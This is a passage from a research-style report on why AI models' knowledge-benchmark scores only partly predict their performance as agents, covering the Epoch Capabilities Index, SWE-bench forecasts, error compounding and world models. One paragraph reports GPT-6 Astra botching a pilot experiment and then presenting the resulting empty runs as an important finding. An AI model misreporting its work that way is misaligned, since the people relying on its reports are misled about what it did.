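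Even if Claudiness is real, it doesn't separate knowledge from action. Its negative side consists of vision and mathematics, not factual knowledge, and two important agent tests, BALROG and SWE-bench Verified, aren't among the benchmarks with the largest weights. It may mostly reflect what Anthropic chose to work on. Epoch takes it as slight evidence that abilities improve because developers work on each of them, rather than because they all depend on one underlying ability. If so, knowledge scores will predict agent scores only while developers keep improving both. Epoch suggests testing this with an unusual benchmark that no developer has trained for, but it is hard to tell what is unusual for a model without knowing what it was trained on.

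### A single scale for many tests

The Epoch Capabilities Index uses the general factor to place models on one scale, even if they took different tests. Each benchmark has a difficulty $D$ and a slope $\alpha$, and a model with capability $C$ has an expected score of

$$\frac{1}{1 + e^{-\alpha (C - D)}}$$

If a benchmark has a difficulty of 150 and a slope of 0.1, a model at 150 on the index should score 50% on it, and a model at 160 should score about 73%. Epoch AI estimates the index values, difficulties and slopes together from published scores, and requires at least four benchmarks per model. It sets the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet has 130 and GPT-5 has 150. When the index launched, a gain of five points was associated with roughly a doubling of the time horizon.

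The index includes agent tests, so it doesn't measure only knowledge. Epoch also publishes versions of the index for particular subjects. A model that scores 170 on the mathematics index does as well in mathematics as a model that scores 170 on the general index normally would.

Newer models also have different profiles. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives GPT-6 Astra a general score of 166 and Claude Fable 5.1 a 164. Astra scored a record 170 in mathematics, but in software engineering it scored 164 and Fable scored 167. Differences of two or three points are small, and scores change as new results arrive. By late October, Mantell and Stewart put Astra at 169 and Fable 5.1 at 166. Still, the pattern resembles the one Epoch found among older Claude and OpenAI models.

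### Comparing models released years apart

Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.73 across all pairs of benchmarks in its comparison. It also sorted the benchmarks into mathematics, coding, reasoning and other. Its summary gives a median of 0.79 within a category and 0.68 across categories. Its description of the method swaps these two numbers, but only the summary's version fits Epoch's conclusion that correlations are nearly as high across categories as within them. Neither number is the correlation between knowledge scores and agent scores, because the categories don't separate agent tests from question tests.

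Some of these pairs may have as few as five models in common. If two tests were unrelated, the scores of five models would still have a rank correlation of 0.7 or more about 12% of the time. The median over many pairs is more reliable than any single correlation, but the pairs aren't independent because they share many of the same models.

An example shows how much a wide range of release dates can raise the correlation. Suppose three models come out in each of three years, and every model beats all those from earlier years on both a knowledge test and an agent test. Within each year, however, the best model on one test is the worst on the other. The rank correlation is then −1 within every year. Over all nine models, it is

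$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum d^2}{n(n^2-1)} = 1 - \frac{6 \times 24}{9 \times 80} = 0.80$$

where $d$ is the difference between a model's two ranks and $n$ is the number of models. Someone choosing among this year's models would do badly to trust the 0.80.

Epoch's data have this problem. The models with measured time horizons range from GPT-2 XL, released in 2019, to Claude Opus 4.5, released in 2025. But Fiction.liveBench covers only models released since December 2024, so its rankings can more easily differ from those of other tests.

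The general factor may also reflect something other than ability. Among children, shoe size and vocabulary rise together because both increase with age. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025) finds a similar problem with model size. Construct validity is how well a test measures what it is supposed to measure. Psychologists study it with factor models, which explain many test scores by a few hidden abilities. Larger language models do better on almost everything, so the main "ability" a factor model finds in them can be little more than a stand-in for size.

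Kearns therefore built a statistical model in which a language model's size affects its abilities, and its abilities affect its test scores, with an allowance for measurement error. On scores from a public leaderboard of open models, this removed the dominant factor and fit the data better than an ordinary factor model. It also predicted scores on new benchmarks better than an existing method based on scaling laws, the formulas that relate a model's performance to its size.

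These results come from question tests, so they don't show how much of Epoch's general factor comes from size. Developers of leading models rarely publish the figures needed to repeat the analysis. But if size and effort raise both knowledge and agent scores, a strong correlation between the two doesn't mean that teaching a model more facts will make it a better agent. For example, most of the benefit of the prediction training that Che and colleagues audited remained when the predictions were wrong.

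### A forecast for early 2026

A correlation is more useful if it can predict scores that don't exist yet. In February 2025, Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) forecast how many problems agents would solve on SWE-bench Verified about a year later. They first fitted a straight line to predict a leading model's Elo rating from its release date. These ratings come from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two models' answers and choose the better one. The researchers then fitted an S-shaped curve from the rating to the agent score:

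$$\text{rating} = c \times \text{date} + d \qquad\qquad \text{score} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(a \times \text{rating} + b)}}$$

The second step predicts success at actions from how much people like a model's answers.

The researchers tested this method on past scores from 38 models. Its typical error was 9.5 percentage points, compared with 12.5 for predicting scores directly from release dates. Using the first principal component instead of the rating reduced the error to 8.2 points, but ratings were available for more of the leading models. All of these tests used question benchmarks, so they are weak evidence that the method would be as accurate for agents.

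Pimpale and colleagues also knew the harness would affect scores. In their own simple harness, with a command line, a Python shell and a tool for editing files, Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved about 33% of the problems. In the best public harness, the same model solved 62.2%. They therefore made one forecast for agents with little elicitation and another for the best agents available.

| Forecast | What happened |
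|---|---|
| Best agents solve 87% in January 2026 | 80.9% (Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025) |
| Agents in a simple harness solve 54% in January 2026 | 77.8% (Claude Opus 4.5, February 2026) |
| Best agents reach 90% around March 2026 | 93.9% by April 2026 (Claude Mythos Preview) |
| Agents in a simple harness reach 90% in January 2028 | 97.0% by September 2026 (Claude Opus 5) |

The results for the best agents come from There's AI For That's *SWE-bench Verified* and Inside Job's *SWE-bench Verified* (2026). The first lists no score above 80.9% before April 2026. The results for simple harnesses come from Wizwand's *Software Engineering on SWE-Bench Verified (SWE-Agent Metrics)* and Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (2026), which both used a small program called mini-SWE-agent.

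The forecast for the best agents was good. It was 6 points too high for January, and the best score passed 90% within about a month of the predicted date. A forecast of no progress beyond 62.2% would have been 19 points too low. The forecast for simple harnesses was 24 points too low, and their scores passed 90% at least 16 months earlier than predicted.

The error for simple harnesses is more informative. In early 2025, a better harness nearly doubled Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score. A year later, Claude Opus 4.5 scored between 77.8% and 79.0% in three harnesses. Developers had probably trained the newer models to do more of what a good harness once did. Pimpale and colleagues had warned that models trained to reason at length might beat their forecast. The models' final scores alone don't show whether chat ratings rose faster than expected or models became better agents at the same chat rating.

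Harnesses still affect scores on other tests. On SWE-Bench Pro, another set of software problems, GPT-5 scored 25 points higher in OpenAI's Codex harness than in one that offered only a command line, according to the Center for AI Safety's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*. For GPT-5.4, the difference was 4 points.

The success of the other forecast is also limited evidence that knowledge scores predict agent scores. It started from release dates, so it could have been right just because agent scores kept rising at a steady rate. The forecast for RE-Bench, a test of machine-learning research, was less precise. The researchers expected agents to match human experts around December 2026, with a 95% interval from August 2025 to May 2033.

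### Replacing an agent test with 100 questions

Agent tests can be expensive to run. *PACE* (Song, Sutawika and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 costs about $1.19 per problem on SWE-bench Verified, or roughly $600 for all 500, while most kinds of ordinary test question cost less than two cents each. The study therefore tried to predict agent scores from just 100 questions.

The researchers started with nearly 60,000 questions from 19 benchmarks and the scores of 14 models. For each agent test, they looked for questions on which the models' results followed the same order as their agent scores. They chose some questions for this reason alone, and others that also captured broad differences between models. They then used a regression to predict a model's agent score from its answers. To test the method, they left out one model at a time, chose the questions using the other 13,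 and predicted the missing model's score.

| Agent test | Average error in points | Rank correlation | Pairs of models ranked correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAIA (research on the web) | 5.8 | 0.79 | 83% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 2.1 | 0.67 | 79% |
| SWE-bench Multimodal | 2.2 | 0.89 | 85% |
| SWT-Bench (writing software tests) | 5.1 | 0.89 | 90% |
| Average | 3.8 | 0.81 | 84% |

The prediction error can be small simply because models' scores are close together. If the scores were spread evenly between 70% and 78%, someone who always guessed 74% would be wrong by only 2 points on average. That may be why SWE-bench Verified has both the smallest error and the worst ranking. The ranking result for that test also depends on how it was calculated. The rank correlation was 0.67 when the researchers repeatedly resampled the agent tasks to allow for chance in the agent scores, but only 0.39 without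 resampling.

Predicting the score of one left-out model is also easier than predicting the scores of a new generation. The 14 models include Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, Kimi K2 and K2.5, and MiniMax M2.1 and M2.5, so the remaining 13 often included a close relative of the one left out. Song and colleagues expect larger errors for models unlike those used to choose the questions, and recommend updating the question set regularly. All the agent scores came from the same harness, so the method predicts how well a model does in that harness rather than how well it could do in a better one.

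SWE-bench Verified consists of coding problems described in text, yet 65 of the 100 questions chosen to predict scores on it tested the understanding of images and only 7 tested writing code. (One question can test several abilities.) Song and colleagues explain that most of the models could already answer the coding questions, so the models differed much more on visual puzzles.

Scores on visual puzzles can predict how well models fix text-only software bugs, even though fixing those bugs doesn't involve visual puzzles. This works because models that are good at the puzzles also tend to be good at software problems, perhaps because they are newer, larger or better trained. A developer could therefore use the 100 questions to decide which models to give a full agent test. But training a model on those questions might raise its predicted score without making it a better agent.

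### Doing Epoch's own work

Agent benchmarks may themselves be poor predictors of performance on ordinary work. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, reviewed three tests built from economically valuable tasks. They concluded that high scores wouldn't show that AI could do whole jobs, because the tasks are well defined and relatively self-contained.

Epoch tried a more direct test by giving models some of its own work. The October 2026 round had 11 tasks in graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on data centers, and research design. Each model received about as much background as a new employee would, along with its own workspace and Google account. It had one attempt at each task and no human help. Graders used the standards Epoch applies to its staff, and a score of 100% meant Epoch could hand the task over to the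 model.

Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) reported in *We tried to automate Epoch* that Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra both averaged 65%. The models may have been less than 65% of the way to doing the job, because the missing parts may be the hardest. They did better on clearly defined work, such as coding and data analysis, than on work that required judgment. For instance, Fable produced a chart too crowded to read easily, even though it had many examples of Epoch's graphic style.

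*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, November 2026) reported results for six models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra. None met the employee standard, not even the two at the top of the Epoch Capabilities Index.

The index compares models with one another rather than with human workers, so a model can lead it and still fall short of what an employer would accept. Epoch's own test is too small to rank models precisely. The October round had 11 tasks, so fully succeeding at one task instead of completely failing it would change a model's average by 9 points. Rankings may also depend on the kind of work. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first on 206 tasks in 11 fields but found it weak at software engineering.

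The finding that no model met the standard also depends on which tasks Epoch kept. Epoch had removed a simple chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable chart on the first try, and it now partly automates that work. The remaining tasks are therefore ones that models had not yet mastered.

Low scores on this work don't necessarily mean that a model failed to use what it knew. In one October task, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models but set the output limit too low for them to finish their answers, so 22% of the runs returned nothing. It then reported these failures as an important finding about the models' abilities. Astra may well have been able to explain why cutting off an answer makes a test invalid. To establish a knowing-doing gap, someone would have to ask it about the same experiment in a separate conversation, as Paglieri and colleagues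 did with rotten food in NetHack.

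## Why accurate predictors can be poor agents

Researchers have compared what models know with what they achieve in seven quite different settings, each with its own definition of both:

| Setting | What counted as knowing | What counted as doing | Who acted | Was the comparison fair? | Likeliest cause of failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Games | Explaining rules and common mistakes | Progress or wins | A model in a harness | Partly: the questions hinted at the danger, and some harnesses discarded useful information | Losing track of the situation, or not recalling a known rule |
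| Small decisions | Calculating the best option, or getting the relevant facts right | A single choice | A model, often without reasoning | Mostly: the model had the same information for both | Not using or combining correct answers |
| Simulated businesses | Naming the current problem | Costs or profits | A model in a harness | Mostly in the supply chain, rarely elsewhere | Misjudging the size of a problem or the value of a remedy |
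| Financial markets | Giving accurate probabilities | Returns | A model or a fixed betting rule | Partly: prices already reflected other traders' forecasts | Forecasts no better than the price |
| Training on prediction | Predicting the result of an action | Tasks completed | A small trained model | Yes, where the researchers also trained on wrong results | Invalid and repeated commands |
| Laboratory biology | Answering written questions | Laboratory tasks completed | A novice advised by a model | Yes between the groups of novices, no between the written test and the laboratory | Wrong advice and lack of practical skill |
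| Scores across models | Scores on question tests | Scores on agent tests | Many models in various harnesses | No: the tasks differed | Unknown, since correlations can't identify a cause |

The knowledge that researchers measured didn't guarantee success in any of these settings, but it was much closer to the decision in some than in others. The model in the bandit test had calculated the choice it had to make, while the supply-chain models had only named a problem, and the virology questions weren't about the novices' experiments. The further the questions are from the decision, the more of the gap may come from knowledge that the questions didn't test.

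The model also did not act in every test. A fixed rule placed the bets in some market tests, and novices did the laboratory work, so those failures are weak evidence about how well a model acts. Only the tests of small decisions show clear knowing-doing gaps. The other failures need different explanations, several of which researchers had studied long before language models were used as agents.

### Small errors over many steps

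An exam question takes one answer, while GPT-6 Astra's win at NetHack took 37,140 turns. Suppose that each step of a task succeeds with probability $p$, that the steps are independent, and that a single mistake ruins the task. The chance of completing $N$ steps is then $p^N$. For 100 steps at 99% and 99.9% reliability, this gives

$$0.99^{100} \approx 0.37 \qquad\qquad 0.999^{100} \approx 0.90$$

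A test of single steps would hardly distinguish these two agents. The same formula also gives the length of task that an agent completes with a success rate of $s$:

$$H_s = \frac{\ln s}{\ln p}$$

A model that is 90% reliable at each step has a 50% chance of completing a task of about 7 steps. At 99% reliability, it has the same chance on a task of about 69 steps, and at 99.9%, about 693. Once a model is reliable, cutting its error rate to a tenth therefore lets it complete tasks about ten times as long with the same success rate.

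*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) tested execution on its own. It gave models a dictionary that paired common five-letter words with whole numbers from −99 to 99. In each turn, the model received one word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. The dictionary supplied all the knowledge and the words supplied the plan, so the model only had to execute it.

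All but the smallest models were almost perfect on the first step, but even the best, Qwen3-32B, completed fewer than half of its runs without a mistake by turn 15. A constant error rate of about 4.5% per turn would produce that result. Larger models lasted much longer than smaller ones, although the task required no extra knowledge. The models could do each step but not all of them in a row. These failures aren't knowing-doing gaps in the strict sense, because the models didn't work out the right total and then give a different one.

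The error rate also rose as the task went on. This could be because models handle long texts less well, or because a model's earlier mistakes make new ones more likely. To separate the two explanations, Sinha and colleagues edited the record of the model's earlier answers so that a chosen share were wrong, then measured accuracy at turn 100. Accuracy fell as that share rose. The largest models were almost perfectly accurate when a long record had no errors, but they too did worse when it contained some. The researchers call this effect self-conditioning. A model trained to continue text may continue a text full of arithmetic mistakes with another mistake.

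Reasoning before each answer removed the effect in the Qwen3 models, even when every earlier answer in the record was wrong. This may be because reinforcement learning rewards correct answers rather than likely text, or because the record leaves out the reasoning from earlier turns. Reasoning also let models complete much longer tasks in a single turn. Without it, DeepSeek-V3 could not reliably add up more than about six numbers, while GPT-5, which reasons first, managed 2,176.

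These scores are from 2025, and nobody seems to have repeated the experiment on the leading models of 2026. An agent with access to a computer could also avoid the problem by writing a short program. But *LEAD* (2026) describes similar failures on long puzzles, even when the plan is obvious or given, and argues that stable execution requires breaking the task into parts.

### Noticing and repairing mistakes

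The formula $p^N$ assumes that an agent never recovers from a mistake. Suppose instead that an agent goes off track on a share $e$ of its steps, and that at each later step it has a chance $r$ of getting back on track. Over a long task, the probability that it is on track at any given moment approaches

$$\frac{r}{r+e} = \frac{0.10}{0.10+0.01} \approx 0.91$$

for an error rate of 1% and a 10% chance of recovery. An agent that never recovers has only a 37% chance of being on track after 100 steps. In this example, a modest ability to repair mistakes is worth about as much as making a tenth as many.

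Many agents recover less often than this. *ReflectPO* (2026) tested Qwen3-8B, a small model, on customer service and on tasks that require a series of tool calls. Between 79% and 96% of its runs contained an error, depending on the test, and the model later recovered from only 19% of its erroneous steps.

*Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) traced the first mistake in 1,122 runs. In 69.5% of them, the agent never recovered to solve the task. In 38.5%, the agent never mentioned the error in its reasoning, and in 72.6% it carried on without correcting the error. If the last two figures cover the same runs, then in at least 34% of runs (72.6 − 38.5) the agent mentioned the error at some point but didn't correct it. Some of these may be knowing-doing gaps, but the agent may also have noticed too late or not known how to repair the damage. Language models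 made these judgments, and two of them agreed reasonably well but not perfectly.

The same analysis suggests that mistakes in actions often result from earlier mistakes. They made up 45% of all mistakes but only 24% of first mistakes. Errors in reasoning and planning made up 35% of all mistakes and 46% of first mistakes. Someone who looked only at the most common error in a failed run could easily miss the mistake that led to it.

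*The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research on long tasks, concludes that if mistakes make further mistakes more likely, runs should tend to go either well or very badly. It treats the assumption that errors are independent as a useful baseline rather than a confirmed law, and notes that researchers can't yet reliably predict what will derail a run.

How much a mistake matters also depends on the task. Li and colleagues searched ahead in their simulated games to calculate the effects of wrong choices. In the household game, 86–90% of wrong choices added at most one step. In a cooking game, 20% of the errors that followed a misread fact made the task impossible to complete, compared with 6% of those that followed a correct reading.

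A harness can catch some errors by repeating each step. If three attempts each have an independent 1% chance of being wrong, the chance that at least two are wrong is

$$3(0.01)^2(0.99) + (0.01)^3 \approx 0.0003$$

At this error rate, the agent would complete about 2,300 steps half the time, rather than 69. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a system that ran for a million steps by dividing the task into small parts, checking for errors and taking votes. But voting helps much less if the attempts make the same mistakes. Sinha and colleagues found that majority voting only slightly increased the number of steps their models could complete.

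### Situations the training data did not cover

An agent's mistakes can also put it in unfamiliar situations. *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2010) studies agents that learn to predict what an expert would do, using examples from situations the expert reached. A good driver rarely heads off the road, so an agent that learns from recordings of good driving has few examples of how to get back on it. It may predict the driver's actions very accurately and still be unable to recover from its first serious mistake.

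Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, give the result in a simple form. Suppose an agent departs from the expert's choice with probability $\epsilon$ in the situations the expert reaches. Over $T$ steps, the expected number of such departures is at most $T\epsilon$. In the worst case, each one puts the agent somewhere so unfamiliar that every remaining step also goes wrong, which adds at most $T$ mistakes. The total is therefore at most

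$$T \times T\epsilon = T^2\epsilon$$

An agent with an error rate of 0.1% per step would make 0.1 mistakes on average over 100 steps if it always stayed in familiar situations. If it can leave them, the worst-case limit is 10 mistakes, and doubling the length of the task raises that limit to 40. In some problems, the number of mistakes actually grows with the square of the task's length.

The remedy is to train the agent on its own mistakes. In a method called DAgger, the agent acts, an expert gives the right action for each situation the agent reached, and the agent trains on these and all earlier examples. If the expert could recover from a wrong move within a few steps, the number of mistakes then grows only in proportion to the length of the task. DAgger did better than earlier methods in a racing game and in Super Mario Bros.

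But plain imitation isn't always this fragile. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) analyzes imitation with logarithmic loss, the usual measure of error in training language models. It proves that the agent's shortfall in reward relative to the expert need not grow with the square of the task's length if the expert always does the same thing in the same situation, the agent uses one policy throughout, and that policy can represent the expert's. If the expert's choices are partly random, this growth can still be unavoidable. In experiments with a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, longer tasks didn't increase the shortfall once rewards were put on the same scale.

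Language models first learn by imitation, as they are trained to continue text that people wrote. Most developers now add reinforcement learning, in which a model acts and learns from the results of its own mistakes. This should reduce the problem for situations that come up in training. It may also be why the Qwen team's agents improved more when their simulator returned errors and incomplete results.

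### Mistaking a choice for evidence

A predictor can also draw the wrong conclusion from its own actions. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch et al., 2021) gives an example with two boxes, one containing a prize and the other a frog. An expert who knows where the prize is always opens the right box, so in recordings of the expert the opened box always contains the prize. A model that learns from the recordings but doesn't know where the prize is will open each box with 50% probability. If it treats its own choice as evidence of where the prize is, as it would the expert's, it then predicts with certainty that it will find the prize, although the true chance is still 50%.

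Their second example is a bandit problem with five arms. The best arm pays out 75% of the time and the others 25%. The expert knows which arm is best, pulls it 60% of the time and pulls each of the others 10% of the time. A model that has learned from this expert pulls arm 3 and wins nothing. If it treats the pull as the expert's, the probability that arm 3 is best becomes

$$\frac{0.6 \times 0.25}{0.6 \times 0.25 + 4 \times 0.1 \times 0.75} \approx 0.33$$

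The model chose arm 3 without knowing which arm was best, so the choice itself is no evidence and only the result counts:

$$\frac{0.25}{0.25 + 4 \times 0.75} \approx 0.08$$

Before the pull, each arm had a 20% chance of being the best. Losing should make arm 3 look worse, but the mistaken calculation makes it look better, so the model becomes more likely to pull it again. In one simulated run, an agent that made this mistake pulled arm 3 on 19 of 20 turns, won five times and never tried the best arm. An agent that made the correct calculation ended up pulling mostly the best arm in all three of its runs.

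In causal terms, a model should treat its own actions as interventions, which can change what happens next but are not evidence about what was already true. Treating them as evidence does no harm if the model can see everything the expert knew, or if its observations soon reveal the rest. Training can also remove this mistake if an expert gives the right action in situations the model itself reached, much as in DAgger.

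Ortega and colleagues expect the same problem when a language model treats a sentence it has just made up as evidence that the sentence is true. This could also help explain self-conditioning, and why the smallest Gemma 2 model kept repeating whichever action was most common in its record. But neither experiment tested this explanation, and a general tendency to repeat text would produce much the same behavior.

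### Accurate on average, wrong where it matters

Even a predictor that handles its own actions correctly will make some errors, and a planner may choose actions because of those errors. Suppose an agent compares 100 actions. Its world model correctly values 99 of them at 1, but values the last at 5 when it is worth −10. An agent that picks the highest predicted value will choose the worst action every time, even though the model is right about the other 99. *Mismatched No More* (2021) warns of this problem and of the reverse case, in which the world model is inaccurate but the agent never does anything that exposes the model's errors.

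*Objective Mismatch in Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (Lambert, Amos and colleagues, 2020) named the underlying problem. Developers train a world model to predict accurately, then use it to choose actions, but improving either the predictions or the actions doesn't necessarily improve the other. In one simulated task, balancing a pole on a moving cart, a controller using the original world model scored 176. The researchers then searched for small changes to the last layer, which holds about 1% of the model's parameters, that would lower the score without making the predictions less accurate. The score fell to 98, while accuracy on the test data slightly improved.

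The researchers had deliberately looked for a harmful change, so their result shows what is possible rather than what usually happens. But they also compared 1,000 world models that they had trained for this task in the ordinary way. Accuracy over the full range of situations had no clear relation to the controller's score, though the relation was stronger when accuracy was measured in situations that a good controller would reach.

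This suggests training the world model mostly on the situations that matter. When Lambert and colleagues did so, the controller learned the task from less data. But training too close to the ideal path made the controller fragile, because small disturbances pushed it into situations the world model didn't cover. It is also hard to know which situations matter before anyone has solved the task. *A Unified View on Solving Objective Mismatch in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wei, Lambert and colleagues, 2023) surveys many attempts to fix the mismatch and reports that a model's predictive accuracy is often uncorrelated with the quality of the actions chosen using it.

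These studies used small numerical simulations, but the same thing can happen wherever a system acts on its most extreme predictions. In the trading experiment by Wang and colleagues, the worst of the five policies bet the most where the forecasts disagreed most with the market.

### Facts that play no part in the choice

A model may have the right knowledge and not use it when choosing an action. If it fails to recall what it knows, a reminder should help. Li and colleagues tested this in 2,783 situations by adding information to the request for an action. Adding the factual questions alone raised JEV's accuracy by 1.8 points. Adding the questions with JEV's own answers raised it by 2.1 points, and adding them with correct answers raised it by 4.0. Most of the 2.1-point gain therefore came from the questions, which may have drawn JEV's attention to the right facts. But the gains were small,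 so failure to recall facts can't explain most of its errors.

Reminders can also lower a model's accuracy. In some household situations, Gemma-4-31B had seen one of the objects it needed but not another. Giving it a correct list of facts, including the places it had not yet searched, cut its accuracy in these situations from 66% to 34%. It went searching instead of fetching the object it had seen.

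In long tasks, an agent may no longer have the information it needs, because harnesses often compress the record to save space. *The Horizon Gap* points out that when a summary is designed to keep information useful for the task, nothing in that design protects a safety rule that hasn't come up since the beginning. An agent that then breaks the rule may still be able to explain, in a separate conversation, why the rule matters.

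An agent can also have every probability right and weigh the costs wrongly. In the supply-chain simulation by Deb and Krishnan, a missed sale costs $20 and keeping a spare unit for a week costs $1. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a customer will want the spare unit this week. Keeping it avoids an expected loss of

$$0.10 \times \$20 = \$2$$

which is more than the $1 it costs. An agent that correctly forecasts 10%, concludes that a sale is unlikely and lets the stock run down has made a good prediction and a bad decision. Something like the opposite may have happened when Claude Sonnet 5 overpaid for air freight.

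To tell whether an agent chose badly because its forecasts were wrong or because it acted poorly on them, researchers have to ask for its probabilities and check whether its choice makes sense given them. Barkan and colleagues did this with programming contracts and found that the errors came mainly from overconfident forecasts.

### Good general agents can predict

Accurate prediction doesn't guarantee good action, but *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that sufficiently general agents need accurate prediction to act well.

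The environment has a finite number of states, and the agent can see the current state and can eventually get from any state to any other. The probabilities of each action's outcomes in a given state stay fixed. Each goal the agent receives has up to $n$ sub-goals, such as reaching one state and then another. The agent always makes the same choice in the same circumstances, and for every such goal, its chance of success is at least $1-\delta$ times that of the best possible agent.

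Anyone who can watch this agent's choices can then work out how the environment behaves. Let $P$ be the true probability that an action leads from one state to another, and $\hat{P}$ the estimate from the agent's choices. The error is at most

$$|\hat{P} - P| \leq \sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

If the true probability is 50% and the agent does at least 90% as well as the best agent, the error is at most about 0.11 for goals with 51 sub-goals and 0.03 for goals with 501.

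The proof amounts to offering the agent a series of bets. Suppose we want to know how often pressing a button opens a door. We ask the agent to press the button 100 times and let it choose between two goals, having the door open at most 50 times or having it open more than 50 times. Its first action shows which goal it chose. We then repeat the offer with other thresholds in place of 50. If a very good agent switches goals at around 70, the door probably opens about 70% of the time. An agent could choose well across all these thresholds only if its policy reflected that number.

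This requirement applies only to agents that can pursue goals over several steps. Richens and colleagues also proved that an agent can be optimal for immediate goals even if its choices contain no information about the environment's probabilities. So a simple controller can do one job well without a detailed world model, as the ordering rule did in the supply chain.

The theorem's assumptions are strong. Real agents can't see everything, and they fail completely at some tasks, and such failures make the guarantee empty. In a test with 20 states and 5 actions, though, the researchers recovered fairly accurate probabilities from agents that failed completely at some goals but did well on average. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that act partly at random and can't see the whole state, and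 shows that a smaller range of goals is enough.

Under the theorem's assumptions, an agent with broad and reliable control must have a good predictive model, but having such a model does not guarantee control. Richens and colleagues note that an agent could have learned a world model and still perform badly because of errors in planning. Someone who knows the rules of chess can predict the exact position after each move, but still has to find a good move. In principle, an accurate world model is enough to work out a good policy, but the calculation may be far too long to carry out.

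The theorem shows only that an observer can extract this knowledge from the agent's choices. The agent may not use it to plan or be able to answer questions about it, so a low score on questions would be weak evidence that a model can't act. The audit by Che and colleagues therefore doesn't contradict the theorem. Their model with mismatched targets became a better agent while its stated predictions became worse, but it still failed at most tasks on a single attempt, and it practiced in only one game.

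### Is the gap only missing knowledge?

One might object that a model with the knowledge needed to act well would do so. On this view, every apparent gap between prediction and action comes from either missing knowledge that the questions didn't test or poor elicitation.

Missing knowledge explains many of the failures. The models in the biology trial often gave novices the wrong DNA sequences, many forecasters were less accurate than the market they bet on, and the office agents had never seen the company's hidden rules. In the supply chain, a model could recognize congestion at the port but lack information about how long it would last.

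Poor elicitation explains other cases, such as GPT-6 Astra's low scores on unfamiliar games when the harness discarded its reasoning, and many of JEV's errors when it had only the log.

Several experiments are harder to explain this way. Gemma 2 wrote down which arm had the highest score, then pulled another one in the same response. Sinha and colleagues gave models all the knowledge and the whole plan, and the models still failed. Qian and colleagues gave agents a perfect simulator, and most did no better with it, although the limit on steps may be part of the reason. Li and colleagues tested JEV and Gemma-4-31B on newly generated cooking games. Both models answered every factual question correctly, but JEV chose the right action 95% of the time and Gemma-4-31B 73%.

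A defender of the objection could reply that these models lacked a different kind of knowledge, such as how to use a simulator or combine several facts. But if every failure to act well counts as missing knowledge, no experiment could disprove the objection. The objection would also no longer imply that giving a model more facts will help, and the models in these experiments already had the facts.

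This reply does not refute the point about elicitation. If a gap disappears when the model reasons first, or when a few lines of code combine its answers, it is specific to that model in that harness. Anyone who used that harness did face the gap, but it is not a fixed limit on the model.

The objection also seems more accurate for newer models that reason. The clearest knowing-doing gaps come from Gemma 2, a 2024 model, and from fast systems that choose without reasoning. In the 1,200 situations where the facts determined the right action, GPT-6.1 made no errors when given only the facts. Of the 86 errors it made when given the log, 62 came from applying a rule whose condition was false. Adding its own answers to the log raised its accuracy by only 0.3 points, because the answers repeated its misreadings. For this model, in short decisions, most of the remaining errors came from not knowing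 the situation.

Misreading a situation is hard to avoid in a long task. An agent with a 99% chance of reading the situation correctly at each step, with independent errors, will make at least one such error in about 95% of 300-step tasks. Whether it completes the task then depends on whether it notices the mistake in time to repair it.

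## What the gap implies for forecasting dangerous autonomy

AI developers publish frameworks that tie stronger safeguards to particular capabilities. They rely on tests to judge whether a model has such a capability before anyone uses it to do serious harm. If a model knows much more than it can do, developers who test its knowledge may add safeguards too early. Developers who test its actions can add them too late if their tests fail to bring out what the model can do.

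### Two thresholds in Anthropic's policy

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy includes a threshold for models that could substantially help people with basic scientific training make biological or similar weapons. In May 2025, Anthropic applied stricter protections to Claude Opus 4. It had not established that the model had reached this threshold, but the model's knowledge and skills in the area had improved so much that the company could no longer rule it out. Claude Opus 4 was later among the models in the randomized biology trial, where novices with models did no better on the core tasks than novices without them.

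Even if the warning came early, it was not necessarily a mistake. The trial was too small to exclude a moderate benefit, and some people who might misuse a model have more training than the trial's participants did. Unnecessary protections would also do far less harm than a successful attack.

Another threshold concerns AI research, because a model that could do most of it might speed up the development of its successors. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, summarizes the conditions in the July 2026 version of the policy. Anthropic must observe or expect capabilities improving at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research. Automated research must also be a plausible cause of the speedup, rather than, for example, faster growth in computing power.

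This threshold depends on a real-world result, so nobody has to guess how closely a test resembles real research. But we can observe the acceleration only after it has started, and it is hard to measure. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR, which had access to internal data, estimated that capabilities were improving about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with an interval of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. The threshold of 2 is well inside that interval.

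Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but not on this study, thinks the company has already crossed it. METR disclosed in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, so outsiders can't easily determine whether the threshold has been crossed. Part of the evidence is Anthropic's faster progress on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines question tests with agent tests, so some of the acceleration could be in what models know rather than what they can do.

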